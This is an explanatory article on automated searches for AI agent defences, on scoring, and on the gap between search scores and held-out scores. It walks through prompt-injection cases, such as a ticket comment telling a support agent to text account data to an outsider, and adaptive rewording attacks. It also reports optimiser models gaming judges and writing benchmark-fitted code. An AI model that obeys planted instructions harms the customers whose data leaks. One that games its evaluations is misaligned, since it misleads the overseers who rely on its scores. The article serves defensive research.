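# Search scores and held-out scores in automated search for AI agent defences

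## How a defence for an AI agent is searched for and scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, answer email, look up records or send payments. The model itself only produces text. The harness, a layer of instructions and code around the model, controls what it reads and which of its proposed actions the computer carries out. The agent's defence is the part of the harness meant to stop harmful actions. Security engineers have mostly written defences by hand, but in 2026 several research groups had a language model write them instead. This model writes a defence, receives the defended agent's results on a fixed set of tasks, and revises the defence. After many rounds, it returns the version with the best score. That version can do worse on tasks not used in the search. Because a defence has to work against new attacks, the size of this difference and how it is measured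 both matter.

### An agent and two ways to attack it

Suppose a telephone company runs a support agent in a chat window. The agent can open customer records, read bills, read and write support tickets, change a tariff and send text messages. Most requests are harmless, such as when a customer logs in and asks why her bill went up. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar simulated telecom service, with 44 tools for accounts, bills, tickets, orders and so on.

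In a direct attack, the user makes the harmful request. For example, a man logs in to his own account and asks for his former wife's home address and recent charges, giving her phone number. In an indirect attack, also called indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and the agent encounters someone else's harmful instruction while working on the user's request. For example, a customer asks about the status of her ticket, and the agent reads a comment on it in which someone else has instructed the agent to text her account details to an outside number.

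The two attacks call for different defences. A defence against the planted comment can compare the proposed action with the customer's request, since the customer never asked for a text message. This comparison doesn't help with the man's request, because he asked for the harmful action himself, and only a rule about whose records he may see will stop it.

A defence can also act at either of two points. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as a pair of functions. The first builds the text that the model reads, and the second turns the model's output into an action or refuses to. In the first, the company could add a standing instruction to treat ticket text as information and never as an order, though the model may not comply. In the second, it could add code that rejects any lookup outside the customer's own account, whatever the model proposes.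 That code would also block legitimate requests, such as one from a mother who manages her son's contract with the company's permission.

Engineers can work through such trade-offs by hand, but slowly. Ruan and colleagues point out that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance and that attackers keep changing their approach, so a person has to go back to the logs after every new failure. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right strictness depends on the model and the right rules depend on the business, which would mean building a new defence for each deployment. Both problems make automation appealing, but automated search for defences is very new. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 that searched over whole agent programs to make them better at ordinary tasks, but the security searches listed in the two papers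 all date from 2026. Most of the results so far come from the groups that built the systems.

### The search loop

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of the loop. Its searches aim to improve mathematics, coding and planning rather than security, but the procedure is the same. Suppose the telephone company prepares 60 tasks: 20 harmless requests, 20 direct attacks and 20 indirect attacks.

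The agent first runs all 60 with its starting harness, and an automatic judge records what happened. A good judge ignores the agent's own account. Chen and colleagues' judges inspect the simulated environment afterwards, for instance to check whether the data reached the attacker.

Next the optimiser, a language model with access to the logs, reads the failures. It finds that the agent handed over a stranger's record in most of the direct attacks, so it writes a candidate defence that checks the account number before each lookup. The agent runs the tasks again under this candidate. Every result goes into an archive, which the optimiser reads before it writes the next version. The second candidate might stop every indirect attack by keeping all ticket text away from the agent's model, but the logs then show that customers no longer get answers about their tickets. The third candidate lets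 the text back in and blocks messages to any number not on the account. The loop continues until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest score.

The search changes only the harness, while the model, tools, tasks and judge stay fixed. To keep them fixed, Wang and colleagues split the optimiser into a Diagnoser, which reads logs but cannot write code, and an Expander, which writes the code. Each candidate runs in an isolated process with no network and no access to the judge, and it may call the model at most 16 times per task. Without that cap, a candidate could get a better result by using more compute.

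The search returns the best candidate rather than the last because a revision can make the defence worse, and later revisions inherit the damage. Wang and colleagues gave several search methods the same budget of 128 revisions. In one method, each revision built on the one before. Its best version let 28.0% of attacks succeed, but its final version let 44.1% succeed. Another method, which could go back to any earlier version that still did enough useful work, got down to 9.3%. It therefore makes sense to keep every version and pick the best at the end, but the choice among dozens or hundreds of candidates then depends on one fixed set of tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a search which accepts revisions on their measured results can overfit, that is, fit the peculiarities of those tasks instead of the underlying problem.

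### From task outcomes to a score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack tasks in which the attacker gets what he wanted. Benign utility is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against indirect attacks, uses both measures and adds utility under attack, which is how often the agent finishes the user's task while a planted instruction is present. An agent that ignores the malicious ticket comment and answers the customer scores higher on this measure than one that stops working when it reads the comment, although both are equally safe.

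A search that ranked candidates by ASR alone would go wrong at once. Here are three harnesses for the support agent, with invented results on the 60 tasks:

| Harness | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Benign utility | ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Refuses every request | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks each lookup | 17 of 20 | 2 of 40 | 85% | 5% | 80 |

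The harness that refuses everything has the best ASR, but it leaves the agent unable to do any useful work. The score in the last column is benign utility minus ASR, in percentage points, which Li and colleagues also use to rank their candidates. On this score, the harness that checks lookups ranks first, at 85 − 5 = 80, and the one that refuses everything ranks last, at 0.

CaMeL, a published defence that keeps the agent's plan of action separate from the data it reads, has behaved much like the refuser in tests. Wang and colleagues tried it with two models on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. With each model, none of the 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 60 harmless tasks. The ASR of 0% alone would have hidden that failure. Li and colleagues got the same results on AgentDyn with three other models. Both teams tested their own rebuilt version of a competitor's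 system, and some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions in outside content, which probably suits CaMeL badly. The zeros may reflect that mismatch more than any general fault in CaMeL.

Subtracting the attack success rate from the task completion rate does not fully solve the problem either. In the same comparison, the starting harness, running GPT-4o-mini, completed 27 of the 60 harmless tasks, and 282 of the 560 attacks against it succeeded. Its score is therefore 45.0 − 50.4 = −5.4, so an agent that refuses everything would score higher, at 0. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the measures separate and having the search build only on candidates that keep at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on every measure of utility.

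The formula also gives one point of utility the same weight as one point of ASR, and not every company would accept that trade-off. The effect of a single task or attack on the score depends on how many of each the task set contains. With 20 harmless tasks and 40 attacks, failing one more harmless task lowers the score by 5 points, and stopping one more attack raises it by 2.5.

### The sealed set and the generalisation gap

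The 80 in the table is a search score. It comes from the search set, the tasks whose results guided the optimiser and then chose the winner. To learn how the winner does elsewhere, the company needs tasks that did neither of these things, a sealed held-out set. Say it has put aside 100 more tasks from the same source, and on these the winner reaches 75% utility and 10% ASR, a score of 65. Then

generalisation gap = held-out score − search score = 65 − 80 = −15 points.

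A negative gap means that the search score was higher than the held-out score. Ding and colleagues instead compare the gain over the starting harness on each set, so their figures are not gaps in this sense.

Li and colleagues keep the search set and the sealed set in separate directories, and their search program has no code path to the sealed one. Sealed results also must not go back to the optimiser, even as a single total, or play any part in choosing the winner. People break this last condition most easily. Many searches keep a validation set, whose results help to pick the final version. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divides the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs, into 45 for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. Only the 34 are sealed, and on those the searched harness showed no significant gain over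 the one it started from. An engineer who looks at a sealed result, dislikes it and runs the search again has turned the sealed set into a validation set.

Separate storage also doesn't stop the optimiser from using prior knowledge of the benchmark. Ding and colleagues ran searches on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and withheld several types of task from the search set. The resulting harnesses still scored close to perfect on the test set. Some had become fixed programs of hard-coded recipes that never called the agent's language model. Ding and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, a much stronger model, drew on prior knowledge of the benchmark to write them.

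Published figures need care for the same reason. *HarnessCompass* (2026), a search for better coding agents, reports results for its 50 search tasks and 450 held-out tasks in neighbouring columns, so readers can work out the gap. Wang and colleagues' headline result is a fall in ASR on AgentDyn from 50.4% to 3.0%. The 3.0% is a search score, because it comes from the same count, 17 of 560, that their search used to compare candidates. It is therefore not directly comparable with another group's held-out figure. They also ran the winning harness with a second model, which is a useful check, but they used the same tasks.

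### Four tests of rising difficulty

Researchers can test a defence on the tasks used in the search, then on held-out tasks from the same source, then on tasks of a different kind, and finally against an attacker who adapts or in real use. A defence that succeeds at one stage can still fail at the next. The stages generally get harder in this order, but there are exceptions, since a defence may do better on an easy unfamiliar benchmark than on its own search set.

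Sealed tasks reveal the crudest overfitting. If every planted comment in the search set used a phone number with the same prefix, a candidate that only blocked that prefix would score well there and fail on sealed tasks with other prefixes. Outside security, scores commonly drop between the search set and held-out tasks. Excluding ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues found a smaller gain on held-out tasks than on the search set in 13 of 15 settings, and in 4 settings the searched harness did worse than the one it started from. *EMHO* (2026), which searches for harnesses for agents that navigate and handle objects, reports runs in which later rounds held or improved the search result while the held-out result levelled off or fell.

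Yet sealed tasks share the quirks of the search tasks when both come from the same source. LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, contains a recurring option to the effect that one of the other answers is right but a stronger result holds. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was correct every time. Three different search systems learned to pick it. It also recurs in the held-out questions, where one harness around a very small model answered 53 of 53 questions correctly when the option was present and 22 of 71 when it was not. The trick raised the held-out score even though the sealing had worked as intended. The support agent's held-out score could be inflated in the same way if one person had written all the attacks and the defence had learned to recognise her style.

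Tasks with different authors, tools or lines of business lack at least some of these shared quirks. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) separates the two questions by testing on held-out tasks from the benchmarks used in the search and on five benchmarks that its first stage did not use.

Nobody revised any of these tasks after seeing the defence. An adaptive attacker tries something, sees how the agent responds, and tries again. *AutoDojo* gives an attacking model six rounds per target and shows it its five best attempts so far. Wang and colleagues similarly used their own search loop to find attacks. They took cases that a harness had already handled safely and searched for new wording of the planted text, leaving the user's task and the attacker's goal unchanged. On AgentDyn they collected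 82 such texts that still let the agent finish the user's task, and 43 of them achieved the attacker's goal against all four other harnesses they tried. A case scored as safe can therefore become unsafe through rewording alone. In live use the company has even less control, because it chooses neither what people ask nor how many times an attacker may try.

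## Statistical theory: why the winning score tends to be too high

A search score can overstate how good a defence is for three reasons. The winning candidate may have scored well by chance on the tasks used to select it. The optimiser may have written a rule that fits a coincidence in those tasks, such as a phrase that occurs only in the attacks. Or the score may measure the wrong thing, so that a candidate gains points without making the agent safer or more useful. Testing on new tasks from the same source reveals the first two problems but often misses the third, because the same judge scores the new tasks.

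### Luck in choosing the winner

Suppose the telephone company can afford only 30 search tasks, 10 harmless requests and 20 attacks. One candidate has a true utility of 80% and a true ASR of 15%, meaning the rates it would show over an unlimited supply of tasks from the same source. Its true score is 65. On any particular 30 tasks it will score somewhat more or less, because the number of successes varies like the number of heads in a run of tosses with a biased coin:

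standard error of utility = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 10) = 12.6 points

standard error of ASR = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 8.0 points

standard error of the score = √(12.6² + 8.0²) ≈ 15 points

The standard error is the typical size of the deviation, so a measured score of 50 or 80 would be unremarkable. These errors cancel out on average for a single candidate, but not when the company tests several candidates and keeps the best.

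Suppose four candidates have exactly these true rates, so none is better than the others, and each is tested on its own 30 tasks. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 80, or 15 points too high. With 20 candidates, the excess is 1.87 standard errors, or 28 points. The normal curve slightly overstates this excess because no score can pass 100, and an exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives about 25. By either estimate, the company would report a score of 90 or more for a defence whose true score is 65. A sealed set would then show a large negative gap, even though nothing is wrong with the winner's code.

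Adding tasks reduces the overestimate slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. With 1,000 harmless requests and 2,000 attacks, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the best of 20 equally good candidates would still score almost 3 points too high.

Chance can also make a worse candidate win. If one candidate has a true score of 75 and another 65, and each is tested on its own 30 tasks, the worse one will come out ahead nearly a third of the time. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, made this point about choosing the settings of statistical classifiers. An estimate that is right on average can still be a poor guide to the best setting if it varies a lot from sample to sample.

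They demonstrated it on 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each. As they tuned the classifier, the error estimate that guided the tuning kept falling, while the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They also measured the bias that comes from choosing the settings once on all the data before splitting off test portions. This made the error rate look better on all 13 standard data sets they tested, by up to 1.2 percentage points. That is small compared with 28 points, but they were tuning only two settings, and the effect was often as large as the difference between competing methods.

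The worked example overstates the problem in one respect. A real search tests all its candidates on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the 30 tasks happen to be easy, every candidate scores higher, which doesn't help any of them beat the others. If every pair of candidates' scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls from 28 points to 20 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 9 at 0.9. High correlations are plausible when each candidate is a revision of an earlier one.

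Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw such correlation among entries to a contest on the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. When they repeatedly split the final test data at random, the scores of the 50 leading entries mostly rose or fell together.

The shared error stays in the winner's score, though, as an unknown amount by which the whole task set was too easy or too hard. Some luck also remains separate for each candidate, because an agent may behave differently on two runs of the same task. Repeated runs average out this run-to-run variation, but only new tasks can deal with the rest of the error.

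### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

The calculation above needs the true rates, which nobody has in practice. Blum and Hardt start from a standard result that does without them. Suppose someone writes K candidates before seeing any results, and then tests them on n tasks drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured rate lies within

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

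of its true rate. A rate here is a single proportion, such as the ASR. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that one fixed candidate's measured rate is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²n). For K candidates, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. For δ = 0.05, in percentage points:

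| Candidates written in advance | 20 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 41 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 7.3 |

If the best of 20 candidates lets through one of 20 attacks, the bound allows its true ASR to be as high as 46%. The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for every candidate at once, whatever their true ASRs. But it depends only weakly on the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises it by 10 points with 20 tasks and by 1.5 points with 1,000 tasks. If defence searches worked this way, trying many candidates would make the winning score only a little less reliable.

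### When the optimiser reads the results

In an automated search, the optimiser writes each candidate after reading how the earlier ones did on the tasks. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate chosen independently of the tasks, so it doesn't cover the twentieth candidate in a search, which depends on them heavily.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. The current candidate completes 8 of the 10 harmless tasks and lets 3 of the 20 attacks through, for a score of 65. The optimiser searches the logs for something that the three successful attacks share and the harmless tasks lack. Some features have nothing to do with safety, such as the mention of a weekday or a certain tariff. If each of these occurs in 30% of all tasks, harmful or harmless, the chance that a given one appears in all three successful attacks and in none of the ten harmless tasks is 0.3³ × 0.7¹⁰, or about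 0.00076. But if the logs contain 1,000 such features, all independent, the chance that at least one fits is slightly better than even.

A candidate that refuses every task with that feature stops the three attacks without lowering utility on the search tasks, so its search score rises from 65 to 80. But it also refuses 30% of all new tasks, so utility there falls to 56%, ASR falls to 10.5%, and the true score drops from 65 to 45.5. The next section describes a real search that produced a rule tied to the names of tools.

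Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, ran a cleaner version of this on random numbers. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, and split them into a training half and a holdout half. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both halves. It then combined the 500 strongest into a rule that predicts the label by vote. Since the attributes carry no information about the label, no rule can be expected to be right more than half the time on new records. This rule was right over 63% of the time on both halves. The holdout contained 10,000 records, far more than the number of tasks in any defence search, but it still failed as a check because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

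Such accidents are easier to find when there is more to adjust. On a heart disease data set, Cawley and Talbot replaced their classifier's one shared setting with a separate setting for each of 13 inputs. The squared-error measure that guided the tuning improved from 42.6 to 37.0, but the error rate on test data rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. A defence written as code can be adjusted in far more ways than a classifier with 13 settings.

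The bound can be repaired by counting every candidate that the search might have written, including those it would have written had the results come out differently, but this makes it much looser. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, so 2^k replaces K. Suppose the optimiser receives only the number of attacks that succeeded in each of 19 rounds. With 20 attacks, there are 21 possible counts per round and 21^19 possible histories, and the bound on the twentieth candidate's ASR exceeds 100 points, which makes it useless. With 1,000 attacks, the bound is 26 points, compared with 5.8 for 20 candidates fixed in advance. Real optimisers also read the logs of each task, which contain far more information than a count.

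These are upper limits, and the usual error may be much smaller. But Blum and Hardt show that a competition entrant can seriously inflate a leaderboard score using only the overall scores of earlier submissions. The entrant submits k lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that got at least half the answers right, and submits their majority vote. The vote beats guessing on the n questions behind the leaderboard by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but it does no better than guessing on other questions. For k candidates fixed in advance, the error grows only with √(ln k / n).

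Something like this attack can occur without anyone intending it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model in a search loop replaces the human analyst, and the overfitting takes the form of code adapted to the benchmark's own configurations. Frontier models wrote such code without any prompt that encouraged cheating. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why overfitting stays small in ordinary machine-learning research done by agents. These agents repeatedly change a training script and request a validation result, so in principle the final gap could be large. The paper's title suggests that compression keeps it small, which fits the counting argument above, since a result that depends on few bits of the data has little room to fit chance patterns.

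### How a sealed set wears out

A sealed set loses its value when a team keeps resuming the search whenever the sealed results disappoint. After a dozen rounds, the published score is the best of twelve, and earlier sealed results influenced most of the twelve designs. The team's decisions have passed information about the sealed tasks to the optimiser, even though it never saw the tasks themselves.

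The textbook remedy is to collect fresh data for every new question. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data this and other approaches need. For m questions fixed in advance, the amount grows with the logarithm of m. With fresh data for each question, it grows in proportion to m, and in the worst case plain averages on reused data do no better. Adding a little random noise to every answer reduces the requirement to roughly the square root of m, because the noise hides the details of individual records.

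Two later methods limit the information more strictly. Dwork and colleagues introduced the first, Thresholdout, in 2015. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program compares it with the same result on the holdout. If the two agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, she receives the holdout value with noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

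Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new leaderboard score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points on a scale of 100, the published best can change only about 20 times, however many entries there are.

The Ladder and Thresholdout could each protect a large sealed set that many teams share, but they can do little for a set of 30 tasks. The Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, and Thresholdout needs at least as much data as the bound for fixed candidates requires. A company with 30 sealed tasks does better to test on them only once.

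A validation set becomes unreliable more slowly when it is used only to choose the final version, but it can be as small as the 10 tasks in the Terminal-Bench experiment. Ding and colleagues chose the final harness by its validation results in 16 settings. This improved the held-out result in some settings but didn't reliably prevent overfitting.

### The evidence from Kaggle

All this suggests that heavily reused test sets should give badly inflated scores. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle as clear evidence that they do. Kaggle entrants see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout a competition, and a private part, used once, decides the final ranking. Public scores were often higher than private ones.

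Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked 120 competitions for overfitting and found little. They looked most closely at 34 competitions that ranked entries by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 points, and it was about as often negative as positive. They found somewhat more overfitting among the top 10% of entries, typically less than 1 point. The most popular competition received 35,247 entries and showed no large overfitting effect. Blum and Hardt had also found little overfitting in the one Kaggle contest they analysed, where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions.

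This is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm, and it counts against the more alarming readings of the theory. It is unclear whether the same holds for a set of 30 tasks. The competition with 35,247 entries had 249,344 public test examples. If all the entries had been fixed in advance, the bound would have put every score within about half a percentage point of the entry's true accuracy. The entrants did adapt to the leaderboard, but with a test set this large, chance had little effect on scores to begin with.

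The five competitions with unusually large differences are closer in size to a defence search. One had an uneven split between public and private data, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. The other three had public or private test sets of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers rather than as cases of overfitting, since small sets give noisy scores anyway. That is reasonable for their question, but it means the reassuring conclusion is based on the large competitions. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting from test set reuse.

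Kaggle entrants also use the test data differently. They train on separate data, and the leaderboard shows them only one number per entry. In a defence search, the optimiser learns from the same tasks that are used to pick the winner, and it reads what happened in each one. The search set is therefore more like Kaggle's training data than its public test data, and nobody expects a score on training data to hold up on new data. A validation set that the optimiser never reads is closer to Kaggle's public test data.

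There are also reasons to expect the winning score to be less inflated in a defence search. The search tries dozens or hundreds of candidates, whereas a popular competition receives thousands of entries. Its candidates resemble each other, and a language model may use some prior knowledge of attacks to write a sensible general rule.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that build machine-learning models, gives some support to this more hopeful view. Earlier researchers had found that such agents' test results got worse as the search went on, and blamed overfitting. The *AIRA_2* team reproduced the decline when agents reported their own evaluation results, but it disappeared under a fixed evaluation procedure. It also made little difference whether they chose the final model using data that had guided the search or data that had not. They concluded that noisy evaluation and lucky data splits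 had caused the earlier decline, not memorisation of the data.

If defence searches behave the same way, fitted rules may be less common than the theory allows. But with 30 tasks, luck alone can still produce a gap of 10 or 20 points, so the Kaggle result is no reason to trust scores from a set of that size.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

Luck and accidental rules both depend on having too few tasks, but a flawed judge can make a score misleading with any number of tasks. Suppose the telephone company's judge counts an attack as successful only if a text message reaches the attacker's number. One candidate blocks all messages to outside numbers but lets the agent copy a customer's details into a ticket that the attacker can read. Its ASR is 0% on the search set and will also be 0% on 1,000 sealed tasks, because the same judge doesn't count leaks through tickets. The generalisation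 gap is therefore zero even though the candidate lets attackers obtain customer data.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares how this happens when an optimiser changes a model's weights, picks the best of several outputs, or rewrites the model's instructions. The last two are close to what a defence search does. In a case from a production system, an automatic optimiser revised a prompt for finding defects, and a judge model assessed the reasons given for each finding. One revision raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This single case comes from Wahi's own earlier work, and the 2026 paper adds mathematics and a worked illustration but no new experiments with language models.

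The illustration shows why a longer search can make matters worse. A model can produce five outputs, and the judge's score is roughly right for the three most common. The rarest appears once in 200 draws and has a true value of only 0.10, but the judge gives it the maximum score of 1.00. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.31. If the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true value at first rises, to a peak of about 0.68 with eight draws. A short search may miss the overrated outputs, but a longer one is increasingly likely to draw one, and the system selects an overrated output whenever one appears. With Wahi's figures, the average true value falls to about 0.29 with 100 draws and 0.10 with 1,000, while the average score keeps rising towards 1.00.

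Not every error in a score does this. A judge that gave every candidate five points too many would still rank them correctly, so the search would pick the right one. Errors do harm when they favour particular behaviour that the optimiser can reach. Wahi also shows that such behaviour can be close to where the search started. Limiting the size of each edit therefore does not guarantee that the search will avoid it, since one added sentence can change what an agent does across thousands of tasks.

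A milder problem is that extra computation can make a score harder to interpret. On CREATE, one of Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, additional model calls could raise both the search score and the held-out score, so it was impossible to tell from either score whether the harness had improved or was only making more calls.

Wahi therefore separates testing on new tasks from scoring with a new judge. New tasks can reveal that a candidate has memorised cases, and a new judge can expose a trick that fools the old judge on every task, but either check used alone can miss the problem the other catches. A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes, and several language models may well share a bias towards long answers or familiar phrases. Even both checks together would have missed the recurring answer option in LiveMath, because the marking was correct and the held-out questions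 repeated the pattern. Finding that pattern took questions of a different kind, or someone reading what the harness had learned to do.

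## A controlled experiment: the same search with and without independent review

A reviewer who has never seen the search tasks might notice rules that fit only those tasks. Li and colleagues built such a reviewer into their search system, EvoSafeHarness, and then ran the search again without it. Their September 2026 study reports search and held-out scores for both versions, so it is probably the most direct test yet of overfitting in a search for agent defences. Without the reviewer, search scores were as high or higher, but held-out scores were lower in all three domains. It is less clear how much of that difference the review itself caused.

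### How EvoSafeHarness works

Each candidate has two parts, a written policy for the model and a program that runs outside it. The program can edit the agent's standing instructions, inspect, rewrite or refuse a tool call before it runs, and inspect the result afterwards. It can also keep records, such as a list of the payments the agent has made so far.

A language model called the Designer writes both parts. It works from a domain specification, which describes the target model, the tools, whom the agent may trust and what it must protect, but doesn't prescribe a defence. The Designer also reads an archive of earlier candidates with their scores and failure logs. The archive starts with only the undefended agent and some principles from published defences such as CaMeL.

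A separate model, the Criticizer, reads each new candidate's policy and code before the candidate runs on any task. It sees the domain specification but not the search tasks, earlier results or the Designer's reasoning. For each rule, it looks for the easiest way around it that would still achieve the attacker's goal, such as renaming a file, moving it, rewording an instruction or using another tool for the same job. If a rule depends on a particular name or phrase and the specification gives no reason for it, the candidate goes back to the Designer for repair and is then reviewed again.

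Because the Criticizer doesn't see the tasks, a rule has to make sense without them. A reviewer who knew that every attack in the search set used a certain file name might accept a rule that blocks that name, while one who didn't know would ask why an attacker couldn't pick another. This kind of review can keep quirks of the search tasks out of the code, but it can't stop the search from choosing a sound candidate that scored well by luck, and it can't correct a judge that measures the wrong thing.

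Candidates that pass review go through four stages of testing. The first checks that the code loads and doesn't change the fixed parts of the system. The second runs 3 tasks, and the third and fourth extend the run to 12 and then 30. After 12 tasks, the system resamples the results 10,000 times to estimate how much chance could have affected them. It drops a candidate only if even an optimistic estimate puts its score more than 10 points below the undefended agent's. When Li and colleagues replayed this procedure on 93 candidates from 22 archives, it used 43.6% fewer tokens than full evaluation and picked the same winner every time.

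A third model role, the Analyzer, then sorts the failures into patterns and notes which changes helped. The Designer reads these notes before its next attempt. When the budget runs out, the system is supposed to return the highest-scoring candidate among those that completed all 30 tasks.

The main tests use tasks from Chen and colleagues' platform, which contains 50 simulated environments. Li and colleagues chose three domains: finance, where the agent trades shares and moves money; telecom; and file system, where it runs commands and handles files. Each domain has 60 training tasks, made up of 20 harmless tasks, 20 direct attacks and 20 indirect attacks. The search scores its candidates on a fixed sample of 30 of these. The published rates are consistent with a sample of 10 harmless tasks and 20 attacks, so one more successful attack would change the attack success rate by 5 percentage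 points, and one more failed harmless task would change the harmless-task success rate by 10. The sealed set has another 100 tasks per domain, with 30 harmless tasks, 35 direct attacks and 35 indirect attacks, so the corresponding changes are 1.4 and 3.3 points.

### The main results on sealed tasks

With review, Li and colleagues produced 15 defences, one for each combination of five target models and three domains. On the sealed tasks, direct attacks succeeded 50.9% of the time on average against the undefended agents and 12.6% of the time against the defended ones. For indirect attacks, the average ASR was 40.4% without a defence and 7.4% with one. Benign utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Of the 1,050 attacks, 385 succeeded against the undefended agents and failed against the defended ones, while 11 did the reverse.

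Their versions of three published defences did worse on at least one measure. Progent, which limits the agent to the privileges each request needs, let through 14.7% of direct and 6.3% of indirect attacks, but utility dropped to 56.4%. CaMeL kept utility at 69.7% but let through 44.3% of direct and 31.1% of indirect attacks. DRIFT, which checks each step against a plan made in advance, kept more utility than either but stopped very few attacks.

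The averages hide large differences between deployments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the attacks without any defence, so there was little for the search to improve. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the file-system domain, the winning defence still let 74.3% of direct attacks succeed.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect attacks on agents that handle banking, travel and office work, the defence found by the search reached 82.8% utility, and no attack succeeded. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its utility was 41.0%. The team also tested frozen defences on unfamiliar tasks from AgentDyn and against an adaptive attacker.

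### The same search without the reviewer

Li and colleagues ran the controlled experiment with one target model, Kimi-K2.5, and one Designer, Claude Opus 4.8. In each domain they ran one search with a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one without. They then ran the winner of each search once on the 100 sealed tasks.

| Domain | With review: search score | With review: held-out score | With review: gap | Without review: search score | Without review: held-out score | Without review: gap |
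|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 69.0 | +4.0 | 65 | 50.5 | −14.5 |
| Telecom | 85 | 85.2 | +0.2 | 95 | 76.2 | −18.8 |
| File system | 35 | 81.4 | +46.4 | 45 | 50.5 | +5.5 |

Removing the reviewer raised the search score by 10 points in telecom and the file system and left it unchanged in finance. On 30 tasks, a 10-point difference can come from two attacks or a single harmless request. On the sealed tasks, the unreviewed winners scored lower than the reviewed ones by 18.6 points in finance, 9.0 in telecom and 31.0 in the file system, or 19.5 on average. An engineer who had only the search scores would therefore have preferred the worse defence in telecom and the file system.

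In the file-system row, the reviewed defence scored 35 in the search and 81.4 on the sealed tasks, so the 30 search tasks must have been much harder for it than the 100 sealed ones. The unreviewed defence also scored higher on the sealed tasks, by 5.5 points, which on its own would suggest no overfitting. Its weakness shows only in comparison with the reviewed defence, which faced the same two sets of tasks.

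The unreviewed defences still helped considerably. They raised Kimi-K2.5's scores by 29 points in finance, 57 in telecom and 43 in the file system, from 21.4, 19.0 and 7.1 without any defence. Their average of 59.1 is also well above the published defences' scores with the same model: 34 for CaMeL, 33 for Progent and 26 for DRIFT. If overfitting did occur, most of the benefit of searching remained.

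### Rules keyed to names

Li and colleagues also ran a blind audit of the winners' code, counting the rules that depended on literal names. In telecom, the unreviewed winner had one such rule and the reviewed winner had none. The rule protected personal data only when the agent called `query_customer` or `query_account`, so it did nothing if a third tool returned the same data. According to the team, this rule gave the unreviewed defence its lead on the search tasks.

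A more reliable rule would check whose data the agent is about to reveal, no matter which tool supplied it. All five telecom defences in the main results had roughly this kind of check, comparing each tool call with the caller's account.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The sealed tasks come from the same simulated telephone company, presumably with the same tool names, so the rule would still have worked whenever an attack used one of the two named tools. It can have lost points only where the data came out some other way. That could easily happen with 44 tools in the domain, but an audit of the code can't show how many of the nine lost points it accounts for. Running both winners on the sealed tasks with the tools renamed would test the brittleness more directly.

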